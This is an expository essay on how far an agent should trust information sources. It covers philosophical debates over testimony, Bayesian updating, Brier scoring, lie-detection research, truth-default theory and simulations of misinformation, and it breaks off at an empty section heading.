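# Which information sources an agent should trust, and how the answer depends on the environment

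## Sources, reliability and trust policies

People get most of their knowledge from sources such as parents, teachers, doctors, newspapers, reference works, measuring instruments and, increasingly, software. They have to decide how far to trust each source, usually without being able to check its reports and often without knowing how reliable it is. Philosophers discuss this problem under the name of testimony, while psychologists and computer scientists mostly speak of source reliability or credibility.

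*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) opens with an everyday case. On social media, Anna sees a remote acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccinating children causes autism. Anna believes, correctly, that it does not. If she had thought highly of this acquaintance, she ought to move at least a little towards the claim. But she also has reason to rate the acquaintance lower for endorsing something she thinks false. The two judgements depend on each other, because how far the post should change her mind about vaccines depends on how reliable the acquaintance is, and her view of the acquaintance depends partly on what she already thinks about vaccines. Ordinary people seem to reason in roughly this way. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports that volunteers given short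 invented scenarios adjusted both their belief in a claim to fit its source and their opinion of a source to fit its claim.

Anna could in principle ignore the acquaintance and look into vaccines herself. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky describes what that takes, using an investigation at the charity evaluator GiveWell into whether insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria. Karnofsky read the standard review of the evidence and many of the studies behind it, and found that the last randomized trial dated from 2001 and that none of the trials had used the modern long-lasting nets. The work also included examining scattered data on whether people hang their nets up and whether mosquitoes have become resistant, and visiting places where charities were handing nets out. The usual view held up fairly well, but with more doubt attached. Karnofsky estimates that 99% of personal beliefs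 rest on some form of trust.

### The basic terms

A source is anything that reports on the world, such as a person, a publication, a thermometer, a website or another AI system. A report asserts that some claim is true or false. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a seashell to explain how asserting differs from showing. When a man takes a seashell out of his pocket, onlookers believe it is there because they see it, but if he only tells them he has one, they have to rely on his word.

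Reliability is the probability that a source's report is correct. It can vary by subject, and it can differ between true and false claims. The agent seldom knows a source's reliability and has to estimate it. The formal literature calls this estimate "trust". Trust can therefore be too high or too low, and it can change even when the source has not. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a passer-by who utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Hearers should give it more weight if they recognize the speaker as a mathematics professor than if they see a nine-year-old child.

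A trust policy is a rule that determines, from what an agent knows about a source, how much the source's reports change the agent's beliefs or actions. The simplest policy is fixed trust, which always gives a source the same weight, whatever it reports. Outcome-based updating adjusts trust by comparing past reports with what turned out to be true, as one would to establish the accuracy of a pregnancy test. Under expectation-based updating, the agent doesn't need to know outcomes. It raises or lowers its trust according to how well a report fits what it already believes, as Anna does when she lowers her trust in her acquaintance. Sperber and colleagues use the word "vigilance" for the checking of sources and messages by which people guard against misinformation. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people keep half an eye on everyone else's path and look harder when someone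 seems "absentminded or aggressive".

How well any such rule works depends on the environment, meaning the facts about the sources and the situation that the agent cannot control.

### What makes a source good or bad

A report is worth having only if the source knows the answer and intends to pass it on. Sperber and colleagues call these two conditions competence and benevolence, though the second can also be called honesty. A source can easily have one without the other. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood but nothing about neurosurgery, and who may still recommend the wrong wood when there is surplus stock to sell. Since competence varies with the topic, and honesty with the audience and the occasion, a single verdict on a person ("she's trustworthy")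 is at best a rough summary. People use such verdicts anyway because finer judgements take effort.

Asserting something also differs from passing evidence along. Collins and colleagues call these the testimonial and the transmission aspects of reliability. When a doctor tells a patient that he has a certain disease, the doctor's word is the evidence. A laboratory that sends the doctor a test result is passing along evidence from the test, so the doctor's worry about the laboratory is whether it has mixed up the samples. Errors accumulate along such a chain. If a yes-or-no test is right 90% of the time and the laboratory, independently, reverses one result in ten, the doctor receives a correct result 82% of the time.

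Unreliable sources can be random, anti-reliable or biased. A random source's reports have no connection with the truth, so they carry no information. An anti-reliable source is wrong more often than chance. A biased source leans towards one kind of report, whatever the facts. Ignorance alone tends to make a source random, because a person who is consistently wrong must either know the right answer and avoid it or have some fixed fault. Merdes and colleagues mention an instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, which reads "hot" when it is cold.

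That thermometer is usable once its owner has noticed the swap. A consistent liar can be useful too, because it "still has a lawful relationship with the truth", as Merdes and colleagues put it. An agent that has recognized the liar can reverse every report, but it can learn nothing from a source that answers at random. Reversal works fully only when there are two possible answers. If a liar names the wrong town out of ten, the agent can rule out that town but still has nine left. The agent also has to recognize the liar first. In simulations by Merdes and colleagues, agents that began with mild trust in a source and had no information beyond its reports never discovered that it was lying.

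### How far one report should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, turns all this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and odds of 3 to 1 to a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

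The prior odds are the agent's odds on the claim before the report, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the report's evidential weight. It is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose a traveller has no idea whether a museum opens on Mondays, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and asks someone who is right 75% of the time, whether or not the museum opens. The chance of hearing "open" is 0.75 if the museum opens and 0.25 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. After hearing "open", the traveller has posterior odds of 3 to 1 and should believe with probability 0.75 that the museum opens. With a random source, both chances are 0.5, the ratio is 1, and the belief stays at 0.5. With a source that is right only 25% of the time, the ratio is one third, and hearing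 "open" lowers the belief to 0.25.

A source that is right 75% of the time produces a belief of 0.75 only when the starting odds are even. Suppose Anna puts the odds on the vaccine claim at 1 to 99, and her acquaintance, who is right 75% of the time, tells her it is true. The same ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of just under 3%, so she has updated by the right amount but still thinks the claim is very unlikely.

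Describing a biased source takes two numbers instead of one, the rate at which it reports something when it is true and the rate when it is false. A report that goes against the source's bias is stronger evidence than one that agrees with it. For example, a mechanic might report a fault in 90% of faulty cars and 60% of sound ones. If the probability of a fault starts at 0.5, a report of a fault has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5, and raises the probability only to 0.6. A report that the car is sound has a ratio of 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the probability to 0.2.

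So far the agent has known how reliable its source is, but in real life it usually doesn't. Merdes and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an old laboratory task in which a participant draws balls from one of two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue, and has to work out which urn it is. The task becomes harder if the proportions are hidden and the participant might be systematically mistaking red for blue. For a single report, if the source is equally accurate on true and false claims, the agent can simply use the average of the reliabilities it thinks possible. Someone who gives equal chances to a source being right 90% of the time or purely random should treat its first report as coming from a source that is right 70% of the time. The second report is harder to handle because the first should already have changed the averages.

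### Measuring success

To compare trust policies, we need to measure how accurate the resulting beliefs are, usually with the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it for yes-or-no events as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who states a probability of 0.75 scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't.

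Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. Under many of the schemes then in use, they could do better by "playing the system". Scoring forecasts by their squared error, with lower scores being better, removes this temptation. If an event has true probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is uncertainty that no forecast can remove, and the second is zero only when f equals p. When p is 0.75, a forecast of 0.75 scores about 0.19 on average, while a forecast of either 1 or 0.5 scores 0.25.

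Brier's original score added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and was twice the modern figure. In Brier's example of ten real forecasts, the score was 0.19 on that scale. Someone who forecast the correct overall frequency of rain, 0.3, every time would have scored 0.42.

The score also shows how much worse an agent does when it misjudges a source. The table assumes even prior odds and compares an agent that knows the source's reliability with one that believes every source is right 75% of the time.

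| Source is right | Likelihood ratio | Belief after "true" | Brier score, reliability known | Brier score, trusted at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% (random) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 25% (anti-reliable) | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

An anti-reliable source is as useful as a reliable one once the agent recognizes that it is anti-reliable, but it does far more damage than a random source if the agent doesn't.

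A related measure, regret, is how much worse a policy did over a period than the best single source would have done.

### What a novice has to go on

All of these calculations need an estimate of reliability, which an outsider to a subject may seem unable to get. Goldman asks what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them in choosing between the experts. A general readiness to believe people doesn't help, because the novice cannot believe both. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later criticism of this line of work, says that a novice can broadly judge either the issue or the people, and that Goldman chose the people because judging the issue requires the experts' training. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about the experts and raises a worry about each.

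- The arguments the experts give. Most of the premises lie inside the specialism, where the novice can't assess them; the novice can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, but a practised debater can produce the same impression.
- Agreement from other experts. Extra voices add nothing if they merely repeat a leader, as a guru's followers do.
- Appraisals by other experts, including credentials. Goldman regards these as agreement in another form, since certifiers pass the people who have mastered the certifiers' own methods and accepted what they take to be the basic facts.
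- Interests and biases. A paid witness is easy enough to discount, but a bias that runs through an entire field is very hard for an outsider to see.
- Track records. To score an expert's past answers the novice would seem to need the right answers, which are just what a novice lacks.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may still be the novice's best evidence, because a question that is hard to answer now may become easy later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things before they become obvious must have some way of knowing that others lack. But jurors can't look up the past performance of witnesses, and many questions never become easy to answer.

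### What varies between environments

How good a trust policy is depends first on how common falsehood is. Suppose nine in ten people in a town are right 90% of the time, the tenth always lies, and a visitor can't tell them apart. A stranger's word is then right 81% of the time, so believing it is sensible. If half the town are liars, the figure drops to 45%, and the visitor would do slightly better by believing the opposite.

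Some errors are also more harmful than others. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers who stop coming avoid some walks up the hill but lose the flock. If the flock is worth twenty such walks, and going up saves it, they should go whenever they think the chance of a wolf is above one in twenty, even if they think the alarm is probably false. The villagers find out each time whether there was a wolf. Madsen and colleagues note that in many settings people have no such history, so they cannot use past outcomes to update their trust in a source.

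The remaining differences lie in how the sources behave. After a newspaper changes owners, its old record is a poor guide to its new reports. Four people who pass on the same rumour may count as only one source. Some sources also change their behaviour in response to trust. A seller can give sound advice on small purchases for years, then mislead a customer who relies on that advice for a large one.

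## Whether to believe sources by default

Philosophers have given two main answers to whether a hearer may believe a speaker without knowing anything about them. Reductionists hold that the hearer first needs a positive reason to trust the speaker. They are called reductionists because they think trust in other people's word reduces to ordinary evidence from perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe the speaker unless there is some reason for doubt.

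In *The Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Academic Communities*, a lecture on simulated communities of scientists, Mayo-Wilson (2013) states the reductionist and anti-reductionist views as rules. The reductionist rule is "Believe others if and only if you have positive reasons to trust them", and the anti-reductionist rule is "Believe others so long as there is no conflicting information". Under either rule, a patient may believe a doctor with a long record of good advice, and a shopper should ignore a proven cheat. The rules differ about strangers whom the listener has no reason to trust or doubt, because only the anti-reductionist rule allows the listener to believe them.

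### The arguments on each side

David Hume gave the classic reductionist account in 1748. Hume held that people believe witnesses because they have learned from experience that witnesses' reports usually match the facts, much as they have learned that dark clouds bring rain. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading modern reductionist, asks for evidence about the particular speaker. In "Against Gullibility" (1994), Fricker argues that a hearer should watch each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, and that a right to believe people without watching for these signs would be a right to be gullible.

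The worry behind this is that people can lie. Simion and Kelp (2020), in *How to Be an Anti-Reductionist*, call it the source problem. It goes roughly like this:

1. Speakers are free to lie.
2. They look after their own interests first.
3. Their interests often differ from the hearer's.
4. So lies should be very common.
5. So a speaker's word alone cannot be enough to justify belief.

The philosopher Paul Faulkner has a stricter version, which Graham (2012) describes and criticizes in *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms*. Faulkner compares a conversation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would do well by cooperating but each has a reason not to. The hearer wants the truth, while the speaker wants influence and would do best to have the hearer's trust while staying free to lie. Faulkner concludes that a hearer always needs some reason to think the speaker means to inform,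 even when the speaker is in fact honest and well informed. Graham points out that many philosophers accept the same description of the game but think a conflict of interest calls for extra evidence only when there is some particular sign of it.

The best-known argument for believing sources by default comes from Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume. Reid observed that children believe what adults tell them long before they could have any evidence that adults are reliable. A child who waited for such evidence would never learn enough to collect it. C. A. J. Coady later extended the point to adults, arguing that hardly anyone has compared as many reports with the facts as Hume's account requires. Most people have never seen a baby born or surveyed a coastline. When they think they have confirmed a report about such things, they have usually compared it with another report.

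In response, Fricker distinguishes children from adults. A small child may have no choice but to believe what it is told. An adult already knows a lot about how people behave, and can use that knowledge to judge each speaker without first proving that testimony in general is reliable. For example, a tourist who has never tested a taxi driver's word can still suspect one who insists on a particular hotel. This is a good reply for ordinary adult life, although much of what the tourist knows about hotels and commissions came from other people. It is less help to a newcomer who doesn't know what motives are usual in a place, and so is more like the child.

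Tyler Burge has tried to justify default belief without appealing to experience. He argues that only something with rational abilities can produce an intelligible statement, and that reason aims at truth. An intelligible statement that someone presents as true therefore comes, on the face of it, from a source of truth, and a hearer may accept it "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Simion and Kelp, who are anti-reductionists themselves, don't think this works, because people also use reason to get what they want, and a well-reasoned plan may include a lie. Burge has replied that presenting the truth is one of reason's primary functions, but another function could still override it in just the cases that worry the reductionist. Burge's argument also doesn't show how often speakers tell the truth, which is what the visitor would most like to know.

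Reductionists can add that a person who believes everything is easy to exploit. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, a paper on the newspaper press, gives an evolutionary version of this argument, in which listeners benefit from communication only if they can tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones. Anti-reductionists reply that their rule makes an exception when there are grounds for doubt, so it doesn't require anyone to keep believing a known swindler. Graham adds that speakers are less selfish than the source problem assumes, because they have absorbed a social norm of telling the truth. The evidence is indirect and comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely selfish proposer would offer almost nothing, yet in many cultures proposers offer around 40%. Graham thinks a similar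 norm keeps people honest when they could gain by lying. Simion and Kelp note that some theorists reject this reading of the game and point to versions with much larger sums. A norm that holds for small sums may fail when a lie would bring in a fortune.

### Which premises depend on the environment

Much of this dispute is about facts that differ from place to place, such as whether lies are common and whether speakers' interests conflict with hearers'. The argument from childhood assumes that the learner can't check much and that the adults nearby are mostly honest. It would have little force for a child raised by confidence tricksters. Mayo-Wilson argues more generally that believing by default is reliable in some settings and not in others, and that demanding reasons can stop a hearer from learning anything in a community of honest and competent people.

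Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Simion and Kelp distinguish whether testimony is reliable from whether the hearer is behaving responsibly. Suppose hardly anybody in a town lies, but a visitor has excellent reason to think that most people there do. If the visitor believes everyone anyway, the resulting beliefs will be mostly true, but the visitor will still have been gullible. Philosophers disagree about whether such beliefs are justified. An agent that only wants accurate beliefs can ignore that question, but it still needs to estimate how often people speak falsely.

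An agent also needs to know how well it can spot falsehoods. Graham, in work that Simion and Kelp discuss, takes a middle position in which hearers need no positive reason to believe what they hear but must filter it for signs of untrustworthiness. Simion and Kelp object that people are so bad at noticing lies that the filter would add almost nothing. Psychologists have measured people's ability to detect lies many times.

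### How common lies would have to be

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. They excluded studies in which the judges had training or aids such as a polygraph. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger and about 52 seconds long. On average, 54% of judgements were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The judges correctly classified 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies.

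From these two figures one can work out how a hearer would do with any mixture of truths and lies. Let q be the share of lies. A hearer who believes everything is right about all the truths and none of the lies, which makes 1 − q of the time. A hearer who disbelieves everything is right q of the time. A hearer who judges case by case, as well as the average person in these studies, is right this often:

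0.61(1 − q) + 0.47q

The table uses the unrounded figures.

| Share of lies | Believe everything | Judge case by case | Disbelieve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 61% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 58% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 51% | 75% |

A hearer does best by believing everything when lies make up less than about 45% of what they are told, and by disbelieving everything when lies make up more than about 54%. Judging case by case is the best policy only between those two points. Its advantage is largest when exactly half the messages are lies, and even then it is only about four percentage points better than believing or disbelieving everything.

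The range is so narrow because the judgements are very weak evidence. People judge 47.55% of lies to be lies, but they also judge 38.66% of truths to be lies, so a feeling that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If 5% of statements are lies, that feeling raises the probability of a lie only to about 6%. A sensible hearer would notice the feeling and still believe the speaker. It would be a mistake to treat the feeling as conclusive, because when most people are honest, nearly everyone who seems to be lying is telling the truth.

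Simion and Kelp object that filtering would make a negligible difference to reliability. If the filter is a hearer's impression of a speaker, this objection is therefore too mild. It is about right for the beliefs that pass the filter, but if the truths the filter rejects also count, a hearer would do far worse with it than without it, unless lies were very common. A better filter could still be useful. Judging case by case beats believing everything when it catches more lies than it rejects truths. If 5% of statements are lies, a method that catches 90% of them must reject fewer than about one truth in twenty to do better than believing everything.

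Becoming more suspicious doesn't make people better at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to reject more truths, and that differences between studies came mostly from how suspicious the judges were. If extra suspicion makes a hearer ten percentage points more accurate on lies and ten points less accurate on truths, overall accuracy stays the same when half the messages are lies, but falls by nine points when one in twenty is a lie.

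The experiments are only a rough guide to real life. In nearly nine in ten samples, the judges heard equal numbers of lies and truths. The judges were mostly students listening to strangers whom they could not question at leisure or check up on, so the results apply best to judging people by their demeanor. The thresholds also depend on sincere mistakes, which an agent that cares about the facts should count in the share of falsehoods along with lies.

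People may well overestimate that share. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025), in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, asked 265 people in Britain what percentage of others they expected to lie to them in any given interaction. The average answer was 37%. That is still below 45%, so even someone who believed it would do better to take people at their word than to go by impressions.

### Truth-default theory

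Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks people already follow this policy without having reasoned their way to it. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people ordinarily believe what others tell them and don't consider that it might be a lie unless something makes them suspicious. Asking volunteers to look for lies makes them suspicious, so the 54% in the laboratory may overstate how alert people are to lies in everyday life. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) gives the example of psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as another volunteer. The real volunteers almost never suspect the impostor.

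Levine thinks believing by default is good on the whole. Trust works well where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, while suspicion helps where deception is widespread or dangerous. Levine also argues in *When to believe lies* that people would "bog down in uncertainty" if they had to assess every piece of information before accepting it. This default lets an occasional liar get away with it, at least for a while. Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection* that people usually discover lies afterwards, through a confession or other evidence, and seldom by watching the speaker. Levine also reports there that most people lie rarely and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. The average rate of lying can therefore be a poor guide to how often a particular speaker lies.

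The formula for judging case by case is called the Park–Levine model, after Hee Sun Park and Levine. It predicts that people's overall accuracy will rise in a straight line as the share of honest messages rises. This follows arithmetically if people's accuracy on truths and on lies stays the same, but people might become more suspicious when lies are more common. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with that share, both for people taking part in the conversation and for people watching it. Any adjustment the judges made was too small to disrupt this pattern.

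The psychologist Chris Street disagrees with Levine about where the tendency to believe comes from. Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* that it is an informed guess. A speaker's behaviour usually gives few useful clues, so people rely on what they know about the situation. In daily life, they know that most people tell the truth. Where they expect lies, they lean towards disbelief. Street cites research in which police officers did so, and other work in which people judged statements to be lies as quickly and easily as they judged them to be true. That would be surprising if belief came first and doubt took extra effort. Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so a defender of the theory can call anything that leads to suspicion a trigger.

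Street and Richardson (2014), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, addressed this disagreement directly. They told people that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers they were about to hear would be truthful, and had them indicate from moment to moment whether they thought the speaker was lying. These expectations influenced their judgements early on, which fits Street's account better than a fixed default. Levine's results point the other way. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that even volunteers whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned towards belief, and reports finding no lean towards disbelief in any later experiment.

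The two theories imply much the same behaviour in everyday conversation, but they differ when someone moves from an honest environment to a dishonest one. A person with Street's flexible guess will start to doubt as soon as the new surroundings seem dishonest, while a person with Levine's default may go on believing until a trigger prompts doubt. There is good evidence that people can use advance warnings, but it is less clear that they notice a change in the rate of lying without being told.

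Both researchers agree that people can do much better than 54% when they have better evidence than a speaker's manner. They can ask what the speaker stands to gain, compare the statement with known facts, or look it up. Street mentions a study in which people who knew the motive behind a statement were almost always right about whether it was true. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) writes that fact-checking is the best way to find out whether a chatbot's answer is accurate, but that people won't check an answer unless something prompts them to doubt it. The essay opens with students who used references that an AI had made up.

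### When mistakes cost different amounts

So far each mistake has counted the same. The reasoning about the boy who cried wolf, where one mistake cost far more than the other, gives a general rule. Let p be the probability that a report is true, C the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Acting then costs (1 − p)C on average and ignoring costs pM. Acting is the cheaper choice when

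p > C/(C + M)

If acting on a false claim is as bad as ignoring a true one, the threshold for acting on a claim is a 50% chance that it is true. Suppose, though, that a traveller is late for a train and doesn't know which platform it leaves from, and a stranger says platform 4. If the stranger is wrong, walking there wastes two minutes. If the stranger is right and the traveller ignores the advice, the traveller misses the train and waits an hour. The threshold here is 2/62, or about 3%, so the traveller should go to platform 4 even if the stranger seems rather unsure.

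Now suppose a stranger on a walk says that a wild mushroom is safe to eat. Someone who ignores the stranger when the stranger is right misses a lunch, but someone who eats the mushroom when the stranger is wrong may die. If poisoning is 10,000 times as bad as missing the lunch, the threshold for eating it is 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99%. Even if 99% of such advice is correct, the walker should leave the mushroom alone. The walker can still believe that the stranger is very probably right, so an argument about whether to believe sources by default doesn't settle whether to act on what they say.

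If 95% of reports in an environment are true, the formula implies that an agent should act on a report unless acting on a false one would do more than nineteen times as much harm as ignoring a true one. Most small talk, directions and opening hours are well below that limit, but medical advice and requests for money may exceed it.

Often the agent can also check, which takes some amount K of time or money. This is worth doing if K is smaller than both (1 − p)C and pM, assuming the check is reliable. The traveller shouldn't spend a minute looking for a timetable if the stranger is 90% likely to be right, because acting on the advice loses only 0.2 minutes on average. The walker shouldn't pay an expert to examine one mushroom, because skipping lunch is a smaller loss than the fee. Checking is most valuable when both mistakes would do a lot of harm. If a caller says that thieves are emptying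 someone's bank account and that the savings must move to a new account today, believing a false warning or ignoring a true one could lose the savings, while ringing the bank takes ten minutes.

The bank call also shows why the reductionist is partly right to fear exploitation. Liars choose when to lie, and they gain most from the lies that harm the hearer most. Falsehoods may be a tiny share of all statements but an enormous share of unexpected calls about moving one's savings. The hearer therefore has to estimate q from reports of the same kind, because using the average for all conversation will make them too trusting when a lie would do the most harm.

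### Trusting good news or rejecting bad news

The same reasoning applies to the news, where much public effort goes into getting people to reject falsehoods. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, used a simulation to test whether getting people to accept reliable reports would help more.

The simulation has 1,000 agents and runs for 1,000 steps. At each step an agent may see a news item, and a few agents see far more news than the rest, as happens with real audiences. Each item has a 5% chance of being misinformation and is otherwise reliable. Agents accept about 60% of reliable items and 30% of misinformation. Acerbi and colleagues take these rates from experiments in which people judged true and fake news, though how well people really tell them apart is a separate question. The overall quality of the environment is the number of reliable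 items accepted minus the number of misinformation items accepted, as a percentage of all the news items agents see.

If 95% of news is reliable and people accept 60% of it, while accepting 30% of the 5% that is misinformation, the starting score should be about 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30, or 55.5. If nobody accepted any misinformation, the score would rise to 57. A campaign against believing misinformation could therefore add at most 1.5 points, because there is so little misinformation to believe. Raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point adds 0.95. In their simulation, Acerbi and colleagues found that raising it from 60% to 61% did about as much good as cutting acceptance of misinformation from 30% to zero.

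By simple arithmetic, the two should break even at a rise of about 1.6 points. The difference seems to arise because the simulation draws individual acceptance rates from a bell curve cut off at zero, so agents would still accept around 8% of misinformation with the average set to zero. This doesn't affect the main result. When Acerbi and colleagues doubled misinformation to 10% of the news, a three-point rise in acceptance of reliable items was still enough to make it the better option. When they had agents start out accepting 90% of misinformation, it took about four points.

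The model by Acerbi and colleagues can also be used to assess believing by default, although they didn't design it for that. An agent that accepted every item would score 95 − 5, or 90, while agents that accept twice as large a share of reliable items as of misinformation score only 55.5. The choosier agents would score higher only if misinformation made up more than about 36% of the news. As with lies, rejecting a large share of the truth is worthwhile only in a very dishonest environment.

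The result depends most on falsehood being rare. The 5% figure comes from studies in the United States and Europe that counted news from sources known for false, misleading or very partisan stories. It leaves out personal posts, group chats and memes, and Acerbi and colleagues warn that the share may be higher in poorer parts of the world. If half of the items were misinformation, stopping people from accepting any of it would do as much good as raising acceptance of reliable news by thirty percentage points.

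Acerbi and colleagues tested two ways in which accepting misinformation might do further damage. In one version, accepting misinformation made agents less willing to accept reliable news. Even when this effect was a hundred times as strong as the matching effect of accepting reliable news, agents still accepted reliable news more readily than misinformation, and raising acceptance of reliable news by one point still helped more than eliminating acceptance of misinformation. In the other version, accepting misinformation made it more common, as a recommendation algorithm might. Misinformation took over only when this effect was about a hundred times as strong as the matching effect for reliable news.

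The more serious weakness is that every item counts the same. One false story that persuades a patient to give up treatment can do more harm than a hundred accurate reports about football do good. With misinformation at 5%, if accepting a piece of it did more than about 25 times as much harm as accepting a reliable item did good, eliminating belief in misinformation would do more good than getting people to accept all reliable news. Acerbi and colleagues doubt that the imbalance is so large. They cite evidence that most misinformation has little effect on behaviour, and argue that for every harmful falsehood there could be an equally valuable reliable report correcting it. The evidence on behaviour is the better reply, because a correction helps only if it reaches the person who believed the falsehood, and most reliable news doesn't correct anything so dangerous.

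The model also doesn't show which campaign is easier to run. Acerbi and colleagues mention experiments in which readers trusted a story more after seeing a note on how journalists had reported it, but labels rating the credibility of news sources have often had no effect. They also want to keep fighting misinformation, since this may be part of the reason it is rare. Some efforts partly backfire. For example, a digital literacy course made people more willing to accept news from prominent mainstream outlets but less willing to accept it from obscure mainstream ones. If a campaign makes people reject one more reliable item in every hundred they see, the harm cancels out most of the possible benefit of ending all belief in misinformation.

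## Learning a source's reliability from its track record

An agent that knows nothing about its sources has to treat them all alike until it starts to find out which of their reports were true. A farmer who reads two weather forecasts every evening knows by the next evening which was right, and after a season has a good idea which one to trust. This kind of outcome-based updating works only if the agent learns the truth while there are still reports to come.

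### Counting right and wrong reports

The obvious method is to count how often a source has been right. The raw proportion is a poor guide when the record is short, because a source with one correct report and no wrong ones would seem infallible. A Bayesian agent avoids this by starting with a prior, which states how likely each possible reliability is before the source has reported anything. The usual choice is a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, which work like imaginary counts of correct and wrong reports. Setting both to 1 gives a flat prior, under which every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, give the agent's estimate after x correct reports out of n:

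estimated reliability = (x + α)/(n + α + β)

From a flat prior, 8 correct reports and 2 wrong ones give an estimated reliability of 9/12, or 0.75. This is also the probability that the next report will be correct, so on a yes-or-no question the agent can give that report a likelihood ratio of 3. After 80 correct reports and 20 wrong ones, the estimate is only slightly higher, at 0.79, but the agent can be much surer of it. The standard deviation of its belief about that reliability falls from 0.12 to 0.04.

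The prior matters most when the record is short. Suppose one hearer starts with a flat prior, while another thinks well of people and starts with α = 18 and β = 2. Both then hear two correct reports and three wrong ones from the same source. The first hearer's estimate is now 0.43, so they should lean slightly against the source's next report. The second hearer's estimate is still 0.80. After 200 correct reports and 300 wrong ones, their estimates are 0.40 and 0.42, so the choice of prior hardly matters. People who disagree about whether to believe sources by default are largely disagreeing about which prior to start with.

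A prior that matches the environment can replace a long record. In the town where nine people in ten are right 90% of the time and the tenth always lies, a visitor who knows these figures learns a lot from one report. If the report turns out to be true, the speaker can't be a liar, and the visitor should trust them at 90%. If it turns out to be false, the probability that the speaker is a liar rises from 10% to 53%. A visitor with a flat prior would move their estimate of the speaker's reliability only to 67% after a true report and 33% after a false one.

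For a biased source, such as the mechanic who finds faults in most cars, the agent has to adjust simple counting by keeping separate counts of the claims that turned out true and the claims that turned out false. It also has to consider which outcomes it gets to see. An employer who hires only the candidates a referee praises will find out when the praise was wrong, but not how the rejected candidates would have done.

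### When a source changes

Full counting gives a report from ten years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. This is appropriate if the source's reliability never changes, but it makes the agent slow to notice when it does. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time for 100 reports, and then only 10% of the time. After 20 more reports, the agent will typically have counted 92 correct reports out of 120. It will still estimate the source's reliability at about 0.76, when it is now 0.1.

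The standard remedy is to discount old reports. Before adding each new report, the agent multiplies all its existing counts, including the imaginary ones, by a factor such as 0.9. A report counts for 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.12 after 20. With this discount, the estimate in the example falls to about 0.2 after the same 20 reports.

Discounting makes the estimate noisier. While the source is stable, the discounted estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for full counting after 100 reports. However long the agent watches, its discounted record is no more informative than a plain count of 19 reports. The table shows the same trade-off for other discount factors.

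| Discount factor | Standard error before the change | Average estimate 5 reports after | Average estimate 20 reports after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full counting) | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The best factor depends on how often the source changes. If its reliability switches between 90% and 10% every 100 reports, a factor of about 0.77 gives the lowest average squared error. The best factor is about 0.92 for a switch every 1,000 reports and about 0.97 for a switch every 10,000. An agent that doesn't know the rate of change has to guess the factor or learn it, and learning takes a long time when changes are rare.

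### Agents that learn how good their advisers are

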